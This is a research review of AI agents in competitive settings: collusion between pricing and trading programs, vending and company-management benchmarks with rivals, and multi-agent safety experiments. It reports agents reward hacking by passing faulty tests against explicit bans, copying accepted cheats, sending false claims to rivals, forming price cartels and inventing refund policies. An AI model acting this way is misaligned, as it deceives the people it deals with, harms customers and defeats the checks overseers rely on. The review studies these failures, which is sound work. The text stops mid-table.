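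Where those conditions did not hold, the programs traded less because they shared a learning bias. Suppose a program places a large order after good news, just as noise traders happen to buy heavily. The price jumps and the program loses money, so it lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and rarely tries one again, which leaves the estimate too low. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and repeats the order, which soon corrects its overestimate. Only the underestimates last, so when all the programs have this bias, they all trade too little and all earn more.

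Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Tran and Yu found an example of the second in their own market. Their Q-learning traders ended up 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but when one trader traded more, its rival did not react and the extra trading was profitable.

Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 contribution for the European Central Bank, reports that trading programs colluded when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. In both cases, collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over well to real markets because programs, unlike people, are not aware of being in an experiment. But the simulated market also has to resemble the real one, and his own results change with the amount of noise.

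### Programs that plan ahead of trend followers

Goldstein also describes newer work with Dou and Ji on programs that can anticipate how a market will develop and plan for it. After good news, these programs bought together until the price was well above the asset's new value, then gradually sold. Their profits came from momentum traders, who buy when prices rise. Knowledge at Wharton's article on the research, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026), calls these traders "positive-feedback investors". The programs did not communicate, and nobody had told them to manipulate the price.

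In this case, better planning made the market less stable, contrary to the equilibrium view. Momentum traders should eventually learn from their losses and stop, but until then each piece of news moves prices more than it warrants.

The usual tests of trading programs would not reveal this behaviour. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, points out that a program trained on recorded prices cannot discover manipulation, because its own trades do not move those prices. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could still discover it.

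### Whether language models retaliate

A high price alone doesn't show whether agents would punish a rival for undercutting it. In Agent Bazaar, for example, firms run by Claude Sonnet settled on prices about 1.9 times their cost, which could reflect a threat of retaliation, habit or caution. Tran and Yu test for such threats by running two copies of the same market. In one, they force an agent to cut its price for one period, and in the other they don't intervene. Both copies use the same random numbers, so any differences should come from the price cut.

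Even a firm that cares only about its current profit lowers its price when a rival does, by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the rival's cut was unprofitable. By this standard, Q-learning programs punish price cuts, since they lowered their prices by 1.3 times the rival's cut. But the test covers only one-period cuts, so it does not address Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding that a longer-lasting cut would be profitable.

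Language models given only a prompt rarely punished a rival's price cut. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine models that did. It matched a 10% cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open-weight models wrote about them in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated, so an agent's written plans are a poor guide to how it will respond.

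Many of the high prices came from fixed habits. In one test, Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts of money by ten. This should not change a firm's best strategy, but six of seven model set-ups moved to a different point between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The researchers also trained small models by reinforcement learning. What the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, learned depended on its training opponent:

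| Opponent in training | What the model learned | Price when paired with a copy | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | To add a fixed markup | Close to competitive | None |
| A program that copied its last price | Never to undercut | About twice its cost | None |
| A program that often undercut it | To match price cuts | Usually about twice its cost | Matched it, making the cut unprofitable in four of nine runs |

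A model trained against the copying program and one trained against the undercutting program can charge the same prices and earn the same profits, differing only in how they respond when a competitor cuts its price. A newcomer could take customers from the first model by undercutting it, because that model would not lower its price in response, while the second would match the cut. Even the second model responded too weakly to make cuts of up to 5% unprofitable for the competitor.

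None of the language models learned the full price war that would have deterred the undercutting program, because they almost never tried it. Tabular Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience. The trained language models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and larger models or longer training might produce more retaliation.

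### When language models cooperate

Language models can also reach a collusive outcome faster than Q-learning programs. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two Gemini agents each chose how much to produce, and the price depended on the total. Both started at the equilibrium, where each produces 5 units and earns 25. One then cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75 units and earning about 28. When the researchers made an agent's opponent overproduce, the agent retaliated, then returned to 3.75 units after the opponent cut back. Cooperation faded in the last rounds, when there was little future profit to protect.

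The agents' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. In a similar game about bidding for a shared resource, one prompt explained that everyone would gain from lower bids, suggested a low bid as a signal and told the agent to punish opponents who took advantage. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents given a longer horizon but no such advice changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on where they started. Agents that saw only the total of everyone's bids behaved erratically, although the total was all they needed to calculate their profit.

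The study shows that owners could create a cartel in a few rounds by giving their agents ordinary-sounding advice about cooperation, but it does not show that language models naturally collude. Whether cooperation is good depends on whom it harms, and in the production game it leaves buyers with fewer units at a higher price.

### How the two kinds of agent fail in a run on a fund

Agents can also settle on outcomes other than competition and collusion, such as a run. In a run, investors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw, even if they would all do better by staying. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares Q-learning programs with language models in this situation.

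Thirty of a fund's 50 investors choose whether to withdraw $1 now or wait. If they all wait, each receives $2 multiplied by the fund's strength, a number between 0 and 1. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out $1 early, so each withdrawal reduces what those who wait receive. At a strength of 0.55, waiting is better than withdrawing only if 13 or fewer of the other 29 withdraw. At strengths between about 0.5 and 0.77, it can therefore be an equilibrium for all 30 to wait or for all 30 to withdraw. Above 0.77, waiting is better whatever the others do.

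The Q-learning programs coordinated well: they all withdrew when the strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language models, copies of DeepSeek's R1, split in the middle range despite identical prompts. Some expected the rest to choose the outcome that was best for everyone, while others expected them to play safe. Each decision made sense given the agent's expectation, but the total number of withdrawals was hard to predict.

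The researchers then replaced the certain payment for waiting with a gamble that had the same average payoff. At a strength of 0.8, for example, an investor who waited received $2 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. The language models compared the averages and behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning programs now withdrew far too often, even at strengths where waiting was always better on average.

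The updating rule explains this. The programs gave each new result a weight of 10%, so every loss reduced the estimated value of waiting by a tenth. Five losses in a row lower the estimate from the correct value of $1.60 to $0.94, below the certain $1 from withdrawing. Such a run has only about a one in 3,000 chance, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. After such a run, the programs mostly withdrew, so they had little chance to correct the estimate. As more of them withdrew, waiting also became worse for the rest. The same kind of bias made Dou and colleagues' traders give up on large orders, but it raised their profits instead of reducing them as it did here.

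The language models did better when each received a slightly different private signal of the fund's strength. They all reasoned that the others would withdraw below some threshold, and their withdrawals closely matched the theoretical prediction. The Q-learning programs withdrew too often when the signals were imprecise. Each design was reliable under conditions in which the other failed, so an owner can't call either one safer in general. The study used one language model making one decision at a time, so it doesn't show what such agents would do if they also learned from repeated losses.

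### Why learning might never settle

Q-learning programs settle partly because researchers make them experiment less and less, whereas real agents have no agreed date on which they all stop learning. Calvano and colleagues found that behaviour became stable only when experimentation had almost ended, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can lock in at that point. Even then, 36% of Calvano's sessions ended in a repeating cycle instead of constant prices. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, where sellers took turns, cycles became more common as the number of possible prices increased.

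Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two agents that learned to play rock-paper-scissors by gradually shifting towards moves that had earned more. When one player's gain was always the other's loss and ties favoured one of them, their play could become chaotic. A tiny difference in their starting choices then led to completely different play later on, even though both players followed fixed rules.

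Galla and Farmer (2013) studied more complicated games by randomly generating two-player games with many possible moves and letting the players learn from past payoffs. Players who quickly forgot the past settled into a single pattern. Players with long memories and similar interests settled into one of a huge number of patterns. When players had long memories and opposed interests, their behaviour was often chaotic, with bursts of rapid change between calm periods, much as in financial markets.

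The chaotic case may become relevant to AI agents because their interests conflict at contested steps and developers are giving them longer memories. This inference comes from simple learning rules in random games. A language model might notice a pattern and change its approach, which could make play either more or less stable.

The market-ecology view applies the idea of unsettled learning to whole markets, treating each trading strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. In a model by Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2021), value investors buy underpriced assets, trend followers buy rising ones and noise traders trade for other reasons. The return on each strategy depends on how much money is invested in each of the three. Money moves towards the more profitable strategies, which slowly makes prices more accurate, but luck makes it hard to tell which strategies those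 are, so the market spends long periods away from equilibrium.

The adjustment is slow because investors need many years of returns to distinguish a good strategy from a lucky one. For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, this takes about 15 years at the usual 5% significance level. By then the mix of competing strategies has probably changed.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar mixture of AI agents, in which trend followers push prices away from their true value and contrarians later pull them back, which can produce a turbulent series of bubbles. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure it in real AI agents. In such a market, Dou and colleagues' planning programs would profit at the trend followers' expense and would earn less as the trend followers ran out of money.

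### Planning months ahead under each outcome

If the other agents settle on competition, a long-horizon agent can expect low profits but fairly predictable prices. An agent buying supplies for the next six months can estimate their price from the sellers' costs. Its main risk is a change in those costs, which it can monitor.

Prices may be just as steady under collusion, but past prices are a worse guide to what happens when the sellers change. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs charged an average of about 1.78 with their usual partners and 1.53 with strangers. At those prices, a seller with costs of $1 a unit that expected to earn 78 cents a unit would earn only 53 cents after a rival replaced its program. Owners of AI agents may replace models every few months, so an agent planning a year ahead should expect at least one such change. The agent should also avoid colluding, since that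 could break its owner's rules or the law even if it raises profits.

Chaotic behaviour limits planning most severely. If small differences between a forecast and reality double every week, a 1% error grows to 64% in six weeks, and a forecast that starts out ten times more accurate stays useful for only about three weeks longer. A more capable model would therefore gain little from planning further ahead, and would do better to make shorter commitments, keep cash in reserve and revise its plan often.

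An agent can't tell from a few months of stable prices whether its market has settled on competition, settled on collusion, or is only calm before a burst of change. It would learn more by testing a small price cut in a simulation with copies of its current rivals. If the rivals ignore the cut, they may be following fixed habits. If they cut their prices by more than the agent did, a plan that depends on undercutting them will probably fail.

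## Long tasks tested with rivals present

Most of the agents in the pricing and trading experiments repeated one kind of decision many times, and METR's long tasks include almost no rivals. A few simulations from 2026 combine long tasks with rivals, so they are the most direct evidence of how the two interact.

### A vending machine business with and without competitors

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested language models that each ran a simulated vending machine alone, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each job is easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens (word fragments). Even without rivals, results varied a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

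*Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the same vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses, gives each agent $500 and one simulated year to run it. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or close down, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Each agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year. Vending-Bench Arena adds competitors with their own machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

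In September 2026 the company ran the same three models both ways. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages:

| Model | Alone (six runs) | Against the other two (four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less with rivals present. GPT-6 Sol came first in both the solo and Arena versions, while Grok and Opus swapped places. The swap means little, because they finished only $164 apart in the Arena. Their solo averages differed by $1,302, which is less than the ±$1,604 margin the solo leaderboard gives for the similar Grok 4.6. Sol's first place in the Arena could also be due to chance. It won three of the four games, and a model no better than the other two would win at least three one time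 in nine.

It is also unclear why earnings fell. The three machines shared a location, so each may have had fewer customers even if no agent responded to another. Splitting one machine's customers three ways should have cut the average balance by about two-thirds, but it fell by only 22%, so either the Arena has more customers or an agent working alone misses many possible sales. The averages also don't show whether results varied more between games than between solo runs, which matters as much for reliability as the average does.

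Two older models showed a larger reversal. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 alone and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524, but GPT-5.5 won when they met in the Arena, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That report relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, although he was citing Andon Labs' results. The reversal is the best sign so far that a model's solo rank can mislead an owner who will use it against competitors.

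Some mistakes do more harm when there are rivals. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, but Claude Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept the price there after sales stopped. In its written reasoning, it called this "premium positioning", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its other mistakes did not depend on rivals: it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also did much worse than earlier Opus models when it worked alone, so rivals explain only part of its poor Arena result.

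Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 over five Arena runs, although it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 had also earned less than Opus 4.7 in tests without rivals, at every reasoning level Andon Labs tested.

A high balance doesn't always mean that an agent was reliable, because some agents lied to suppliers or agreed on prices with competitors.

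### Eight companies in one market

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a larger market in which eight companies compete for 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $500,000 and sells products in three quality tiers to three groups of customers. Every seven days, the agent in charge can change prices, stock, advertising, research and customer service. It can also build capacity, bid for large orders or buy market reports. Many decisions pay off late. New capacity takes three to seven weeks, and development projects typically take 45 to 150 days. The agent starts each seven-day period with a new conversation, so it must rely on its own notes and a short briefing to remember earlier plans.

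The researchers measured both how much each model earned and how it affected its rivals. To measure the effect of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, they ran one market with eight different models and another in which a program with a fixed policy ran Sol's company instead. Both markets used the same random seed, so they started from the same economic conditions, and the other seven models could adapt in each. The researchers did this for every model under three seeds, for a total of 27 markets and 216 company results.

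A company's score is its final cash plus what its remaining stock would sell for, minus its starting value. The next table gives average results in thousands of dollars. The last two columns compare each model with the fixed program in the same company:

| Model | Score | Gain over the fixed program | Combined effect on the seven rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | +116 | +350 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | +132 | −221 |
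| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | +23 | +134 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | +14 | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | +109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 |

Only three of the eight models made money on average. Two-thirds of the 216 companies finished with a loss, but only 16 went bankrupt. The fixed program lost $47,000 on average but still did better than five of the models. The comparison slightly favors the program, because the researchers chose its policy by testing candidates in 75 simulated markets beforehand. It still shows that an agent can adapt for 500 days and do worse than a program that never changes its policy.

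The ranking was fairly stable. When the researchers ran all nine line-ups twice more under one seed and averaged the results, the models finished in the same order, although some swapped places in individual runs. Qwen's small profit was less reliable because its average changed sign between runs. GPT-6 Astra also leads the solo Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, and GPT-5.6 Sol is fourth there, so ability measured in solo tests seems to carry over to some competitive tasks.

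Astra and Sol had opposite effects on their rivals. With Astra in the market, the other companies cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue, so they ended up better off. With Sol, they lost more revenue than they saved. For every dollar that Sol gained over the fixed program, its rivals together lost about $1.68, compared with the $1 they would have lost in a zero-sum contest. But Sol's effect on the market's total score was negative under only two of the three seeds, while Astra's was positive under all three. Even with Astra, the companies as a group lost money, though less than they did with the fixed program.

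Yan and colleagues also estimated how each model affected each of its rivals, which gives 56 pairs. Some estimates were very large. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored $346,000 more on average when Qwen ran a competing company than when the fixed program ran it. But most effects varied too much between runs to be useful, and in only four pairs was the average effect larger than its standard deviation over five comparisons. Chance would produce about five such pairs if no model affected another and the five comparisons were independent. The four pairs are therefore weak evidence that particular models help or hurt particular rivals.

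The researchers suggest reasons for some of the effects, based on the agents' notes and decisions. For instance, Doubao followed DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes discounted further, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent more on development when Sol was a competitor. They present these explanations as hypotheses, since they did not test whether changing the behaviour would remove the effect.

### Retraining both sides for ten generations

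The models in CEO Arena adapt through their notes and are not retrained. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) retrained the models on both sides of a contest. In a simplified New York City, 150 Blue agents try to reach their destinations while 100 Red agents try to talk them into passing billboards, which earns advertising revenue. Blue agents don't know who is Red, and if they ignored everyone they could miss good advice from other Blue agents.

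All 250 agents began as copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B. After each round of journeys, the researchers labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable and trained the models on them. They repeated this ten times. Training rewarded Blue agents for reaching their destinations without passing billboards, and Red agents for exploiting Blue's remaining weaknesses.

Before any training, 46.0% of Blue agents reached their destinations. The rate rose and fell over the generations and peaked at 57.3% in the tenth. Those figures include agents that passed a billboard on the way. The share of Blue agents that passed a billboard was lowest in the eighth generation, at 70.7%, so the generation that arrived most often was not the hardest to divert.

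Even the rise in task success is uncertain. The two rates correspond to 69 and 86 of 150 agents. If each rate comes from a single run, chance could explain much of the difference. If ten generations all had a true success rate of 50%, the best would typically reach about 56% by chance, and those six points are more than half of the 11-point gain.

Blue agents rejected more than 90% of the suggestions to go straight to a billboard, in every generation. Repeated attempts can overcome this resistance, since an agent that gives in 10% of the time has a 72% chance of giving in at least once in 12 attempts. But Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to delayed or indirect influence, in which an agent rejects the suggestion and ends up at a billboard later. Some agents may also have passed one by accident. A run without Red agents would show how often that happens.

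On the arms-race view, if Red improves as fast as Blue, Blue's success rate should stay roughly flat. Blue's small, uneven gain after ten generations fits this view, but it could equally mean that neither side learned much from training. Testing the final Blue model against the original Red model would help distinguish these explanations. If Blue succeeded 75% of the time, Red's training must have cancelled much of Blue's progress, but if the rate were still 57%, Red had learned nothing that made it a harder opponent. Without such a test, CONSCIENTIA provides only weak support for the arms-race view.

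### Five simulated towns over 15 days

Other agents can affect a long-running agent even if they aren't competing for the same customers or trying to mislead it. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergence World*, using five copies of a simulated town with ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, kept memories and diaries, could vote on new rules, and had to maintain their energy to stay alive. Every town had the same tools, starting resources and laws, including bans on theft, violence and arson.

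After 15 days, the towns had little in common:

| Model | Survivors out of ten | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No recorded crimes; 98% of votes approved the proposal |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; every agent died within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, no votes and little coordination |
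| Mixture of all four | 3 | Crimes rose quickly and then levelled off; voters often disagreed |

These results come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the same broad outcome every time, though the numbers varied.

An agent can fail over a long period without being attacked. Agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed few crimes and never voted to remove anyone, so they most likely died from running out of energy. A short test of whether an agent could find food or use a tool might have missed this failure, because the agents had to keep doing tasks like these for days.

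In the mixed town, the survivors built further plans on a step that had failed. They approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux, and the town's records listed it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for the arrival, writing a welcome letter and adopting a formal procedure. Solo agents also build on their own unnoticed mistakes, but here several agents shared the false belief, so one could not easily correct another.

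Agents also behaved differently in the mixed town than copies of the same model did in a town of their own. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. The study broadly supports this, but it can't show which neighbours caused which change, because moving a model to the mixed town replaced most of its neighbours at once and no town had only one agent. The agents also had no single task to complete, so the study measures survival and conduct rather than how often agents succeed at a long task.

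The towns had diverged within the first week, so an owner watching a similar population might have time to step in before it collapsed. That would have been harder in the Grok town, where the last agent died on or before the fourth day. The researchers noticed these early differences after they knew how each town had ended. Predicting the outcome of a new town would be a better test.

### Failure to adapt when there are no rivals

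Agents can fail in a changing environment even without competitors. In an experiment from September 2026, agents saw evidence that their environment had changed but did not revise their plans. Training on varied environments helped. When a benchmark includes rivals, researchers can easily mistake this kind of failure for an effect of competition.

Opus 4.8's expensive Coke may be an example. The agent could see that sales had stopped, but it didn't change the price. It would also have lost sales this way if customers had lost interest in Coke. Training agents to notice change and act on it could therefore make them more reliable among rivals too.

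If Opus had cut its price, however, its competitors could have cut theirs again. Learning to respond to a cold summer or a bankrupt supplier gives an agent no practice with competitors that react to its response.

A tester could separate the effect of changing prices from the effect of rivals' responses by recording competitors' prices in one Arena game and replaying them in another. The replayed prices would change but not react to the agent. Suppose an agent finishes with $10,000 against fixed prices, $8,500 against the recording and $7,000 against live competitors. It loses $1,500 because prices change and another $1,500 because rivals respond to it. If price changes caused most of the loss, varied training might be enough, but if rivals' responses did, the agent would need practice against opponents that adapt.

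### Whether any study changes only the rivals

None of these studies changes only the number of rivals, or only how much they adapt, while keeping everything else about the task the same:

| Study | Number of other agents | How their adaptation varies | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | None or two in the September comparison | It doesn't; all rivals can adapt | Agents share a location and can trade |
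| CEO Arena | Always seven | A fixed program replaces one model | That company's skill and strategy |
| CONSCIENTIA | Always 249, including 100 opponents | Training updates the opponents each generation | Training updates the Blue agents too |
| Emergence World | Nine at the start | It doesn't; all agents have memory | The model behind most or all of the agents |

Simpler experiments have come closer. Calvano and colleagues, for example, compared markets with two, three and four sellers, but their programs only set prices.

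The vending comparison is the best evidence on how the number of rivals affects agents, because the same models ran nearly the same business with no competitors and with two. It covers only those two cases, so it can't show whether a third or tenth competitor would matter as much as the first. The shared location may also account for some of the loss.

CEO Arena comes closest to testing adaptation. Replacing the fixed program with a language model cost each rival an average of about $10,000 across the eight models, or 2% of its starting cash. The average effect of a single model on each rival ranged from a gain of $50,000 to a loss of $74,000, so there is no sign that an adaptive competitor is always worse for the others than a fixed one. The choice of model mattered more, but the experiment can't separate the effects of skill and adaptation because they changed together.

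Yan and colleagues mention another 2026 benchmark, CoffeeBench, which tests one coffee-roasting company against fixed types of background agent. Fixing the types makes it easier to compare the tested companies, but a tester would still have to vary the background agents to learn how much they affect the results.

A better experiment would be affordable. A tester could run the same agent with no competitors, then with one, three and seven, adding customers each time to keep the number per machine constant. Playing 20 games of each size would take 300 simulated years, counting each agent's year separately. Andon Labs puts the cost of one solo year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. If a year with rivals costs the same, the experiment would cost about $31,000 with Sol or $243,000 with Astra.

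To measure adaptation, the tester could then repeat the games with competitors that follow fixed rules. These competitors need no language model, so the extra games with Sol would cost only about $6,000. They should be about as hard to beat at the start of the year as the adaptive ones. Otherwise, the tester could mistake a difference in skill for an effect of adaptation.

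## Whether safe conduct holds as the number of agents grows

A reliable agent keeps to its owner's rules, including when it works among other agents. Developers mostly check behaviour by testing one agent at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such tests can miss miscoordination, conflict and collusion, because these arise from how agents interact and can occur without a defect in any one agent. Several experiments and one large incident in 2026 provide evidence on this claim.

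### How one accepted cheat spread through teams

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six main models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions banned code written to get past a particular test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete properly. Agents that broke the ban to pass the faulty test were reward hacking, meaning they got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

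When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of their members' submissions, 94% of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

That contrast does not establish that seeing the cheat caused the cheating, because the teams produced their own records, and accepted cheats would have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy. The causal evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled what the record contained. When he added one accepted cheat, the share of Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%.

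Luna's high starting rate probably came from a sentence telling agents the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

In other experiments, every agent saw the same cheat and only its label differed. Agents copied it much less often if the record did not mark it as accepted, but most still copied it when it was labeled "rejected". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Even when a cheat is rejected, other agents can still see code that passes the test. Removing rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid did not try this.

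Agents carried the habit over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite ranking of developers in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. In their experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%. So an owner can't assume that one developer's models will resist bad examples better than another's.

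### Larger groups and the spread of cheating

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, he set one agent to cheat and 64 to be honest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

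The 44% and 2% figures are weaker causal evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours after the first round. Agents can also start cheating for other reasons, as 14% did in a separate experiment after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. Vaid did choose which networks had honest agents that posted warnings, and the share of cheaters in those networks reached only 12%, compared with 30% in networks without them. Spread also depends heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network again contained a planted cheater.

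Group size alone had no clear effect. When agents had an empty record, none of 155 cheated in teams of seven, and two of 159 did in teams of 256.

Hu and colleagues analysed when cheating grows as agents learn from one another's code. Suppose each agent sees k passing solutions. If one of them is a cheat, the agent copies it with probability θ. If none is, the agent solves the problem honestly with probability u. When a small fraction x of passing solutions are cheats, an agent has a chance of about kx of seeing one. The fraction of cheats among the next round's passing solutions is then roughly

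x × kθ / u

Cheating spreads if kθ/u is greater than one and dies out if it is less, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying, and u is how often agents solve the problem. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, kθ/u is about 0.56 on an easy problem that agents solve 90% of the time, but about 1.67 on a hard one that they solve 30% of the time. The formula does not include the number of agents. In the experiments, honest solutions usually diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks, cheating sometimes continued or even grew after the agent that introduced it had left.

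An automatic check can spread cheating in a working system too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The system saved every proof that passed the check to the library, including fraudulent ones, so agents found these when they looked there for useful techniques.

### False claims and cartels among vending agents

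Competing agents, unlike coding teammates with a shared goal, have a reason to mislead one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents in 20 one-year runs of Vending-Bench Arena. It counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide the market, even if the email had no effect. Cutting prices independently and pooling orders to suppliers did not count.

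Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails without being told which models had sent them, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Together they labelled 12.6% of emails as misaligned, including at least one in every run. The figure was 11.5% with a Gemini model as the judge and 10.4% with a GPT model. All three judges could be missing cases, since each found only four of the seven emails that one of the researchers had labelled misaligned in a sample of 50.

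False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, or 8% of all emails. Collusion made up about 21%, or just under 3% of all emails. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes, since the Claude judge found no clear intent to mislead in any of the 131 cases where it could check a summary of the agent's reasoning. But it found knowing misrepresentation behind 69 emails that looked innocent. Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had read those records within the previous simulated day.

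The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the judge, had the highest rate, so it did not seem to favour its own emails. The exact ranking is unreliable because some models sent very few emails, one of them only 21. Models that earned more when working alone were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails.

Agents that received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. For an agent that would otherwise do so 10% of the time, that means about 15%. The link remained when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself, but they could not establish that the first email caused the second. Misaligned emails became less common during the year, which suggests that these exchanges did not keep setting off more of them.

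Some of the agents formed cartels. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that three of them called theirs the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed after one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". The Harvard researchers Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung, who described the case, used the same simulations as Li and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

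A later game had similar results. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and still finished with the highest average balance. An agent that breaks a cartel agreement may benefit customers. These agreements were explicit, unlike tacit collusion, so someone reading the emails could have detected them.

The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited such behaviour. Some of it, such as inventing company policies to avoid giving refunds, had nothing to do with rivals. The studies didn't test instructions that banned price-fixing and false claims, so they can't show how often agents would break an explicit rule under competition.

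### Selfish strategies in groups of up to 256

An agent can also follow its owner's instructions exactly and still harm the group. Willis and colleagues asked three small models to write strategies for three games, with instructions to serve either the group or themselves. The models turned these strategies into code, which made it practical to test groups of four to 256 agents.

In the public goods game, agents choose whether to contribute to a shared fund. Groups using Claude or GPT strategies did well while most agents had cooperative instructions, but their total payoff dropped sharply once only around 40% had them. Gemini's groups did fairly well in this game even when every agent had selfish instructions. But in a game about harvesting a resource that regrows, 64 Gemini agents with cooperative instructions got only about half of the possible gain.

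The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs. The next table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. A payoff of 0% is the worst possible total for the group and 100% is the best:

| Game | Payoff in groups of 4 | Payoff in groups of 64 | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
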